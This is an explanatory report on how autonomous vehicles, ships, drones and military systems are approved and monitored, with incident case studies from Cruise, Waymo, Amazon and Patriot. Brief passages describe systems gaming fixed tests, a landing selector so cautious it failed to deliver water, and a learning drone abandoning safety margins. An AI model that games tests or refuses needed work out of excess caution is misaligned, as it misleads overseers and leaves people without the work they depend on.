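Britain has the most complete law on what happens when nobody is driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally by itself. It does not count as driving by itself if a person is watching the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so the arrangement Uber used in Tempe would not qualify.

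Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for the way it drives. The company needs a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. If the vehicle can make whole journeys with nobody in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee these journeys and deal with breakdowns and other problems.

Some vehicles will have a person in the driving seat who can take over when the car signals them to. The Act calls this person the "user-in-charge" and protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives while the system is on. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and passengers' seat belts, and for driving properly once they have had enough time to take over. An insurer normally compensates victims and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

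The government must publish safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not express this standard as a number. It makes it a crime for the companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if this causes death or serious injury. The offence addresses the weakness of any scheme that relies on the manufacturer's evidence, which is that assessors may not know about tests the manufacturer has not disclosed.

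Most of this is not yet in operation. The government planned to complete the detailed rules in the second half of 2027 and to allow small passenger services under a separate permit scheme from spring 2026.

### Ships and the MASS Code

A shipowner applies for approval to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The flag state often leaves the technical examination to a classification society such as DNV or Lloyd's Register. Each country set its own requirements for early autonomous ships. The IMO's code for maritime autonomous surface ships, the MASS Code, gives countries a common starting point. The IMO adopted it in May 2026, and countries have been able to apply it voluntarily since 1 July.

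The code sets goals for the ship. Each goal has functional requirements, which state what the ship must be able to do, and each requirement has an expected performance, which helps an assessor judge whether the ship can do it. For keeping a lookout, the goal might be constant awareness of the ship's surroundings. A functional requirement might be to detect small boats in any weather in which the ship may sail. The owner could meet it with radar, thermal cameras, a person ashore or a combination. Traditional rules would more likely state how many people must be on the bridge.

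The applicant starts with a concept of operations and an operational envelope, the shipping counterpart of the operational design domain. A risk assessment follows, and the design must include fallback states for when the ship leaves its envelope or loses its link to shore. The right fallback depends on where the ship is, since drifting is far more dangerous in a busy strait than in the open sea.

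The code requires every ship to have a human master, however autonomous the ship is. The master must have the means to intervene when necessary, but can be elsewhere if the technology makes being aboard unnecessary. The code keeps the master mainly for legal reasons. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a qualified master in charge of each ship, and many other treaties give the master duties, such as helping people in distress. Keeping the master avoids having to rewrite all these treaties.

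A master ashore may not understand a collision-avoidance decision in time to change it. The master would then be as badly placed as the parcel fleet's supervisor, but with a captain's legal liability. The requirement for means to intervene helps only if flag states test whether a person can use them in the time available.

Masters and other staff ashore work in remote operation centres, which the code treats as part of the ship's operation. A centre needs suitable equipment, trained staff and clear procedures for handing over control, so that two people never each think the other is in charge. Inspection could be difficult when the centre is abroad. Norwegian officials, for example, have no automatic right to enter a centre in Singapore that operates a Norwegian-flagged ship.

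The IMO plans to collect experience with the voluntary code and start work on a mandatory version in 2028. It aims to adopt that version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032 through the main treaty on safety at sea. The code covers cargo ships first, so approval of a ferry such as Japan's Olympia Dream Seto still depends on its own government's judgement.

### Five questions, six answers

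| Regime | Who applies | Main evidence | How safe | Who is responsible | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU drones, specific category | Operator | Risk assessment, with design evidence for riskier flights | SORA's limits on deaths | Operator, and a remote pilot if one can intervene | National authority, and EASA for riskier designs |
| US drones, proposed Part 108 | Operator for flights, manufacturer for aircraft | Operating plans and a declaration of compliance | Limits on weight, fleet size and population density | Operating company | FAA |
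| UN rules for cars | Manufacturer | Safety management system, safety case, tests | A competent and careful driver | Manufacturer for the vehicle, national law for the rest | Approval authority, where approval comes before sale |
| US cars | Nobody at federal level | Manufacturer's own certification | No federal standard for automated driving | Varies by state | NHTSA afterwards, some states beforehand |
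| British cars | Company behind the system | Proof of safe and legal driving | At least a careful and competent driver | Authorised company or licensed operator | Government |
| Ships, MASS Code | Shipowner | Concept of operations, risk assessment, tests | Broadly that of a conventional ship | Human master, with the company | Flag state |

The rules differ most on who is responsible. Britain and the American drone proposal place responsibility mainly on a company, which can change the design, the staffing and the training. Shipping rules leave it partly with an individual who may control none of these. The company is the better choice for a system such as the parcel fleet, because the system's worst mistakes would trigger no alert and only the company could have prevented them.

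Only SORA states its target as a number. Because nobody measures after approval whether the target is met, it is no more demanding than a phrase such as "careful and competent".

### Goals or fixed tests

Most of these regimes are moving from fixed requirements towards goals. The clearest argument for this is that fixed requirements are based on the machines that existed when they were written. For example, American standards that assume a driver's seat can delay approval of a vehicle that doesn't need one. The drone maker EagleNXT made a similar complaint about Part 108, which would forbid any single failure from causing a loss of control. It said that fully redundant power systems are not feasible for drones under 55 lb and that the requirement should depend on how much damage the aircraft could do. The company has a commercial interest in this change, but a 1 kg drone over a field does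 need less protection than a 25 kg drone over houses.

Fixed tests also give manufacturers an incentive to prepare for the test rather than for real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, which regulators exposed in 2015. A learned component could have the same fault without anyone intending it. If an authority published the 200 gardens it used to test whether a parcel drone could choose a safe drop point, developers would soon train on similar gardens, and the pass rate would rise faster than safety.

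One argument against goal-based rules is that authorities may lack the experts to judge whether a goal has been met. An inspector can check a braking distance with a tape measure, but to review a safety argument about a neural network, an authority needs people who could have built one, and companies pay such people more. An authority without enough of them may check only that the documents are complete. In *The Great Drone Debate*, Daleo (2026) reports doubts about whether the FAA can enforce Part 108 even after writing it.

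Delegating the detail to industry standards saves the authority work, but those standards may be inadequate or biased. Robinson, the helicopter manufacturer, told the FAA that adequate standards for these drones do not yet exist and that the companies writing them have too many conflicts of interest. Robinson has its own interest in the matter, because its customers compete with drones for some jobs. Its concern about conflicts of interest is still valid for new technology, because nearly everyone who knows enough to write a standard works for a company that must meet it. The FAA can reduce the effect of these conflicts by taking part in the standards committees and refusing weak standards.

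Safety cases are also harder to compare than test results such as braking distances from the same speed, because their claims, operating domains and assumptions can differ. Airbus warned that judging drone operations case by case could lead to different and possibly conflicting solutions in the same airspace. In the UN system, if one country's authority accepts a weak safety case, other countries may have to admit the car, and manufacturers will learn which authority is easiest to persuade.

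Flexible rules burden small organisations most. A large delivery company can hire a team to write its safety arguments, but Iowa's transport department told the FAA that the cost of Part 108 would outweigh the benefit for its short flights. The EU's standard scenarios address this problem well. Operators with simple jobs follow a fixed list of requirements and submit a declaration, and only unusual operations need their own safety argument.

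The sensible way to approve machines with learned components is to require both a safety case and a minimum standard of performance in the authority's own tests. The authority would change these tests often and never publish the exact cases. For parcel drones, they might include a pond covered in duckweed and a dummy under a picnic blanket. Every applicant would face the same tests, so the authority could compare results and would need less expertise to spot a bad system. Passing would not be enough for approval, since a few hundred cases can expose only fairly common faults, but a drone that lowered its parcel onto the dummy would be rejected however good its safety case looked.

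## Clearing military systems for use

Armed forces approve most of their unmanned systems themselves, outside the civil rules. A military certifier usually works for the organisation that bought the system and will use it, whereas a civil aviation authority has no stake in whether a parcel company's drones fly. In the US Navy, Naval Air Systems Command both buys aircraft and clears them for flight. The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command may both buy and use equipment. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin work by October 2027 and that officials will consult Congress about giving it authority to buy equipment.

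This arrangement makes sense because a commander can compare the risk of a drone crash with the risk of sending a driver down a mined road, which a civil authority cannot do. But a commander who needs the drone next month also has a motive to accept weak evidence.

Military systems also face an enemy who wants them to fail, which makes failure estimates based on chance less reliable. In the parcel fleet's illustrative fault tree, a frozen camera and a missed check coincide on one drop in 10 million, or about once in 55 years at 500 deliveries a day. If an army used the same drones to carry medical supplies, an enemy who found a way to cause both faults together could repeat it on every flight. Testers therefore need people who try to defeat the system, as well as a record of ordinary flights.

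### Three separate reviews

Some military systems are designed to kill, so "safe" cannot simply mean harmless. Reviewers ask three questions, each of which needs its own answer.

| Review | Question | Usual US reviewer | What could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness or platform safety | Can the machine move without endangering people by accident? | The service's technical authority | A drone loses control and falls on a barracks |
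| Weapon-system safety | Does the weapon stay inactive until someone authorised orders its use? | A service safety board | A software fault releases a weapon during maintenance |
| Legality | Can the force use the weapon within the law of war? | Military lawyers | A weapon works as designed but cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers |

An unarmed supply drone normally needs only the platform review. The legal review comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires member states to check whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a military target.

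Lawyers could often judge whether an older weapon was lawful from a description of it. If a learned component selects targets, the judgement depends on the component's error rates in particular surroundings, so the lawyers need the engineers' test results. They may also need to repeat the review after the component is retrained, even though the weapon looks the same.

### The 2021 safety precepts

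The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) updates a guide from 2007. It contains nine precepts on managing a programme, twelve on operating the system and fifteen on designing it. The precepts are recommendations, and a programme may depart from one if it records an engineering reason and the official responsible for accepting the added risk approves.

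The guide distinguishes a "command entity", which must be a human, from a "control entity", which may be software. The human can authorise software to control a machine and can withdraw that authority. The software can also transfer control to other software, and the guide requires a human at the top of this chain but does not limit its length. The dangers it lists include "perverse instantiation", in which a system causes unintended harm to complete its mission.

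The precepts supplement MIL-STD-882E, the department's general safety standard, which ranks each hazard by severity and probability. A programme manager may accept low and medium risks. Higher risks must be accepted by more senior acquisition officials, with the agreement of a user representative. This gives the people who will operate the machine a say, although everyone involved works for the department.

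The standard requires the closest scrutiny for software that controls a dangerous function when nobody can intervene. This scrutiny includes analysis of the code, which helps little with a neural network.

### A landing-site selector in naval tests

*Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, examines how existing naval tests would apply to a machine that makes a decision normally made by a pilot. They studied a UH-1 helicopter with software that chose where to land when delivering supplies to US Marines. The system scanned the ground with a laser, looked for a clear and fairly level place, and planned an escape route in case something moved into the way. A qualified pilot was aboard on every flight.

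The navy tests new equipment in two stages. Developmental tests check whether it meets the contract, and operational tests check whether ordinary users can do the job with it in realistic conditions. Costello and colleagues retrospectively applied both standards to flights from a demonstration programme.

| | Developmental stage | Operational stage |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Prepared sites in Virginia, December 2017 to January 2018 | Sites chosen by Marines in the Californian desert, April to May 2018 |
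| Flights | 6 | 15 |
| Autonomous landings | 33 | 46 |
| Standard | Measurable limits on size, slope and obstacles | Whether a qualified pilot would agree with the decision |
| Result | Pass | Unsuitable for the mission |

In Virginia, the software avoided equipment cases that the testers had put on the ground, and it abandoned an approach when someone drove a golf cart into the landing zone. It never broke a contract requirement, but it stopped searching as soon as it found a landing site that met them all. Twice on one flight, that site was too close to a road or to people, and the pilot picked a better one.

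The software had more difficulty in the desert. It treated anything 28 cm high as an obstacle, including tumbleweed that the helicopter's downdraught would have blown away. On the first flight it accepted only two of four landing zones. At a dirt runway, it avoided the sandbags that Marines had laid out to show the pilot where to land. On another flight it could not find an acceptable place to deliver drinking water, so the pilot landed by hand. The software did well when landing in a dust cloud that hid the ground completely, a condition that worries pilots.

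According to Costello and colleagues, none of the demonstrator's decisions would have been unsafe, but senior officers who qualify helicopter pilots agreed unanimously that it was not ready to make a pilot's decisions. The result is better evidence about the tests than about what software can do, because the demonstrator had deliberately wide safety margins, such as a slope limit half the helicopter's own. The safety record is also short. By the zero-failure rule, 46 landings rule out only an unsafe-landing rate above about 6%, and the pilot had taken over at some of the harder sites.

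The study also shows why refusing to act is a more serious failure in military use. If a parcel drone refuses to deliver to a garden, its owner has to refund the customer, but troops in a desert may depend on the water that a military drone is carrying.

### Approving the machine and the judgment

The navy normally makes two separate decisions before a helicopter flies a mission. Engineers clear the aircraft on the assumption that a qualified pilot will fly it. A commanding officer then qualifies the pilot, based partly on flying hours and examinations but ultimately on trust that the pilot will make good decisions when something unexpected happens. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, describes clearing the aircraft as an engineering process and qualifying the pilot as largely a trust process.

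Autonomy merges the clearance of equipment with the clearance of its operator, because the equipment that engineers inspect now also makes the decisions. Engineers have no accepted measure of judgment, and a commanding officer cannot assess a landing program the way they would assess a pilot, through interviews and several years of observation.

Costello and colleagues propose certifying what the system will not do. They start with the checklist navy and Marine pilots use for landing sites, which covers size, slope, wind, elevation, escape route and engine power. The software may choose freely while every item is within limits, and returns to known behaviour when any item is outside them. This form of run-time assurance turns part of the pilot's judgment into limits that engineers can test. This method would not have delivered the water, because the software failed there by being too cautious.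 Certifiers would still need a separate measure of how often the system completes its job.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The US Air Force took a different approach with the X-62A, the aircraft that carried the gradual safety filter in September 2024. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force's Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning began flying it in December 2022, and in 2023 they flew mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot.

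The clearance relied on testing and safeguards around the networks, which nobody certified as safe in themselves. Engineers tested each version in simulation first, and the flights progressed in steps towards close encounters. If the aircraft exceeded set limits, its computers disconnected the experimental controller and returned to the F-16's ordinary flight controls. The two pilots aboard could also disconnect it. DARPA reported 21 flights by September 2023, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The pilots did not need to use the safety switch in the mock combat.

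The method is very useful for research because civil certification could hardly have kept up with so many changes. But it relies on trusted controls and pilots who can take over, and an unmanned aircraft has the controls but no pilot to take over.

### Directive 3000.09

For weapons, the United States adds a policy decision to the three technical and legal reviews. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

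The 2023 edition requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before use in the field. Three officials decide each time, including the policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A working group gathers the evidence for them but does not decide (Breaking Defense, 2023).

Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided that they do not start choosing their own targets if they lose contact with the operator
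- supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

Exempt weapons still need testing. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the whole system in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator. After a software change, engineers repeat earlier tests to check that safety features still work, and they must test any new operating state separately. Operators must be able to understand the system's status and know how to switch it off.

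Outsiders cannot tell how well this works. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to another Breaking Defense (2023) article. After the new edition appeared, DefenseScoop (2023) asked for months whether any system had been approved, but officials declined to discuss specific weapons. Secrecy about a weapon's abilities is understandable, but the department could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers without revealing those abilities.

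The rules are also changing. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, so a programme manager should check which edition is in force before relying on details from 2023.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's best-known rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. US officials told the UN talks in 2018 that the right level varies by weapon, by situation and even by function within one weapon. A commander who understands the weapon may exercise that judgment earlier, when deciding where, when and against what to activate it. People who authorise or operate the weapon must also follow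 the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The phrase is compatible with most levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This flexibility makes sense for a ship's missile defences, which may have only seconds to act. It also makes the rule hard for a system to fail, because nobody has defined an inappropriate level.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to set more definite requirements in its draft of the 2027 defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, give operators enough information to monitor them, and record how they selected targets. The department would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. An assessor could check most of these requirements. But the office that would oversee the testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.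 Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the Senate bill had passed only in committee by mid-October.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Two friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 Iraq war show how little a human decision may add to safety. Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

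The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile because the aircraft's path fitted the stored criteria. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British inquiry found that those criteria were too broad and that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked the codes for one type of signal and had poor communications with other units, so the crew had little evidence to check the classification against.

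In the F/A-18's case, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders ordered the launchers readied but did not intend to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, readying the launchers fired the missiles.

The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The identification equipment had already performed badly in exercises. The board also noted that, with some 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, the systems had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in a million, which would be excellent in most tests, could have caused several shootdowns.

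These crews had the authority to intervene, but one lacked the information to do so and the other did not understand what its command would do, so the limits of human vigilance were only part of the problem. The directive also exempts supervised systems such as Patriot-type defences from senior review, so the best-documented failures come from a group that gets less scrutiny. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the directive's new edition would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis (Gallego, 2026).

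### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. At a conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says that more than 100 states favoured new law but Russia's objections defeated the plan. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

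The best argument for a treaty is that unpredictable weapons weaken human responsibility for attacks. The law of war requires people to judge before an attack whether they can spare civilians. A commander cannot make that judgment about a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict, and afterwards a court may have no one it can fairly hold responsible. National reviews do not solve this, since each state checks its own weapons in secret. Supporters also want to act before such weapons become common, as governments did in 1995 when they banned lasers designed to blind.

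Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. Opponents of new binding rules argue that existing law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. Their strongest argument is that a ban would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a software update could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one overnight. States that obeyed a ban might then face adversaries who had secretly ignored it. A broad ban could also remove defences that protect people from attacks too fast for humans to respond to.

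Many governments favour a position in between, which would prohibit weapons that people cannot use lawfully and regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets, the area they cover and how long they operate. This would leave missile defences in place, but governments would still have to agree which weapons to prohibit.

The verification problem weakens the case for relying on a treaty alone, but a treaty would still help by guiding states that intend to comply. A treaty that required only human control could allow the arrangement that failed with Patriot, where a person gave the order. Limits on time, area and targets would be more useful, because testers can check whether a weapon stays within them.

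## Monitoring and updating after approval

Civil and military authorities both approve one version of a system for stated conditions, but systems are later updated and conditions change. Engineers use the term "drift" for the growing difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions it operates in. For example, customers in the parcel fleet's suburbs might buy trampolines or replace their lawns with paving, so the photographs used to train the network would resemble real gardens a little less each year.

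Some dangers are too rare to appear before approval. A fault that affects one drop in 100,000 would probably not occur in 10,000 test drops. At 500 deliveries a day, it would occur about every 200 days in the illustrative fleet, and every two days in a fleet 100 times larger. The owner will change the software to correct such faults, and each change can introduce new ones.

### What to count

Accidents are a poor early warning because someone may already be hurt by the time one occurs. A monitoring programme therefore relies on leading indicators, which are events that tend to become more common before an accident. The thresholds below are invented for the parcel fleet.

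| What the owner counts | What a rise could mean | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses, such as passing within 2 m of a wire or crane | Obstacle detection has got worse | 9 in a month for a review, 12 for a halt |
| Interventions by the supervisor | The aircraft are making mistakes that people can see | A cluster on one route or software version |
| Exits from the operational design domain, such as a gust above 10 m/s | Forecasts or route planning are too optimistic | More than one flight in 200 |
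| Gardens that the monitor flags as unfamiliar | The gardens or the camera have changed | A week at 7%, up from about 5% |

A fall can be bad news too. If interventions halve, the aircraft may have improved, or the supervisors may have stopped looking.

These counts leave out confident mistakes that trigger no alert, so the owner also needs people to check a random sample of ordinary drops. If they review 50 a day, or 1,500 a month, they would expect seven or eight bad choices a month at the 0.5% error rate from the earlier example with held-out gardens. If the error rate had not changed, they would find fifteen or more in about 1% of months.

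*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reviews the American and European guidance and finds that it becomes vague about the work needed once a system is in use, or leaves that work to developers and operators.

### Telling a rise from chance

Suppose the parcel fleet has averaged four near misses a month over the past year and has nine this month. If near misses happen independently at a constant rate, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution. With a mean of m, the probability of exactly k is:

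P(k) = e<sup>−m</sup> m<sup>k</sup> / k!

With m = 4, the probabilities for nine and above add up to 2.1%. The average of four is estimated from only 48 events, and allowing for that raises the probability to about 3%. The owner should also check how much the fleet flew. If it made 50% more deliveries than usual this month, the expected number is six, and nine or more would happen by chance 15% of the time.

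An owner who tracks six indicators makes 72 monthly comparisons a year and, with a 2% probability of a false alarm in each, should expect one or two false alarms a year. A threshold of 12 would produce a false alarm only about once in 15 years if all six indicators behaved alike, but it would miss most real problems. If an update doubled the true rate to eight a month, the fleet would reach 12 in only 11% of months, compared with 41% for nine.

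The table therefore has two thresholds, one for a review and one for a halt. A review takes an engineer a few days, so the owner can accept some false alarms, but a halt needs stronger evidence. If an event is serious enough, it justifies a halt without any statistics. For example, if a drone lowers a parcel onto a child, the owner should stop all drops that day.

### Who may ground the fleet

Even a day can be too long to wait before responding to a faulty software update. On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone cut power to its six propellers 66 m above a test site in Pendleton, Oregon, and fell. Four minutes later a second MK30 did the same at 56 m. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports the NTSB's finding that a software update had made the drones' lidar, which measures distance with laser light, more prone to false readings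 in rain. Because of these readings, the software registered that the aircraft had landed and switched off the motors. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes, an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

Amazon paused flights and changed the software, and the FAA approved the changes in March 2025, according to DroneXL (2025). A spokesperson said only that Amazon had used several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident. That is the right kind of correction, but outsiders can't judge whether it has worked without more details.

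The MK30's next well-known accident involved a different hazard, but again there was little time to respond. On 1 October 2025, workers in Tolleson, Arizona, put up a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8:00 a.m. A drone hit the crane at 9:49, and a second drone hit it while the operator was still examining the damage, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*.

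Aircraft with the same software will often make the same mistake in the same place, and a committee cannot meet within four minutes to decide whether to ground them. The parcel fleet therefore needs an automatic rule, such as stopping all launches and landing the other aircraft after one is lost without explanation. Any supervisor should also be able to ground the fleet, but only someone without delivery targets should decide when to restart it.

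Waymo divides the power in a similar way. Its Field Safety Committee can restrict driving immediately, and its Safety Board later decides whether to issue a recall. Sierra Daily News reports that new California rules also let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, which must then leave it.

### What companies must report: Cruise in 2023

Authorities learn about most incidents from the companies involved. American robotaxi companies must report crashes to NHTSA, the most serious within five days, and EU rules generally give aircraft operators 72 hours to report accidents and other serious occurrences. These reports can be incomplete. In the best-known case, Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about a 2023 crash in San Francisco omitted that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

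On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the robotaxi pulled over, as it was programmed to do after such collisions, and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

Many Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began meeting regulators. According to the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, staff intended to play the video and let regulators see the dragging for themselves. Connection problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

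The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. According to a California State Assembly document, these were its deployment permit and its permit to test without a person in the car. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. Nobody knows how well the change would have worked in service, because General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before driverless rides had resumed.

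The technical fault could be fixed. The incomplete disclosure did at least as much damage, because a regulator that cannot trust a company's account of a crash has little reason to trust its safety case.

### A recall over school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on. The company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why. A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it move off.

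| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo's own monitoring finds |
| October | Engineers investigate a rising number of cases and find the cause |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee orders an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs it in stages |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

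Waymo's monitoring worked here, although it took more than five weeks to get from the first case to a decision. Crash reports alone would not have revealed the problem, because no car hit anyone. Outsiders supplied much of the evidence. NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report from Atlanta, and the Austin school district documented 19 violations.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three more cases after Waymo finished installing the fixes.

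The behaviour continued into 2026. In the January case, a remote agent wrongly told a car that a bus had no active signals. The car already had the new software, but the update had not addressed errors by remote agents.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. The problem outlasted the fix, but the fix may still have reduced how often it occurred. The fault had been widespread for only about nine weeks beforehand, so even a much lower weekly rate over the following months could account for most of the incidents. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also quotes Waymo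 as saying that it has had no citations since March. Publishing the monthly numbers of incidents and school-bus encounters would let others check whether the rate fell.

### When the correction is a restriction

An operator can respond faster by narrowing the operating domain than by changing the software. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a high flood risk, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

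A month after this correction, on 20 May, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo used official weather alerts to plan its restrictions, but the car reached the water before any flash-flood alert was issued (Claims Journal, 2026). Such restrictions work only if the alert comes before the hazard. Waymo then suspended service in four more cities.

Freeway roadworks proved even harder. In April, Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the way it tracked planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the errors to the software, which either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding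 other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another closure, on Highway 101, so the June correction had failed within five months. Six days later, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also stopped freeway driving in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Stopping a whole class of driving is severe, but proportionate when the company has already had two chances to correct the same behaviour.

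### Releasing an update

The owner of a frozen model can treat each update as a small project with four steps.

The first is to work out what the change affects. The school-bus fault shows how hard this is, because the feature that made the cars move off was old, and only the predictions it used had changed. Engineers need to trace a changed output to every part of the system that relies on it. The effects of retraining a network are even harder to contain, because retraining can alter all the weights at once. If the parcel fleet's owner retrains the drop network to avoid ponds, the network may choose patios more often, where people sit.

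Next, the engineers repeat the earlier tests, including those that seem unrelated to the change, and add tests for the fault they are correcting. They can also run the new version on aircraft in service while the old one stays in control, then compare the two versions' choices.

The third step is a staged release to a few aircraft, which catches only gross faults. Two of the 20 parcel drones would normally have 0.4 near misses a month between them. Three or more in a month would be a strong warning, since the chance of that is 0.8% if the near-miss rate is unchanged and 76% if the new version is ten times worse. If the new version is only twice as bad, the chance is about 5%, so the owner would probably release it to the whole fleet.

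Finally, the owner needs to be able to restore the old version, which means keeping it installed or ready to install and checking that it still works with the current maps and sensors. Restoring it doesn't help if it has the same fault. The flood recall covered Waymo's software from as far back as March 2022, so the company had to restrict where its cars drove instead.

### Learning in service

A system that learns in service skips all four steps. The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which developers train before deployment, from learning AI, which keeps adapting afterwards and would need extra monitoring. Existing guidance limits approvals to fixed models, so learning AI has no ordinary route to approval in aviation.

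Apart from the loss of test evidence, a machine that learns from its own experience gets misleading lessons because accidents are rare. Suppose a parcel drone learns from customers' complaints. If it lowers parcels close to people 500 times without hurting anyone, it receives 500 signals that this is acceptable. By the time an accident corrects the lesson, the drone may have abandoned a safety margin that its designers included for good reason.

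Run-time assurance could let a drone learn to hold steady in gusts within fixed height and speed limits, but it could not make learning safe for the drop network.

### Approving changes in advance

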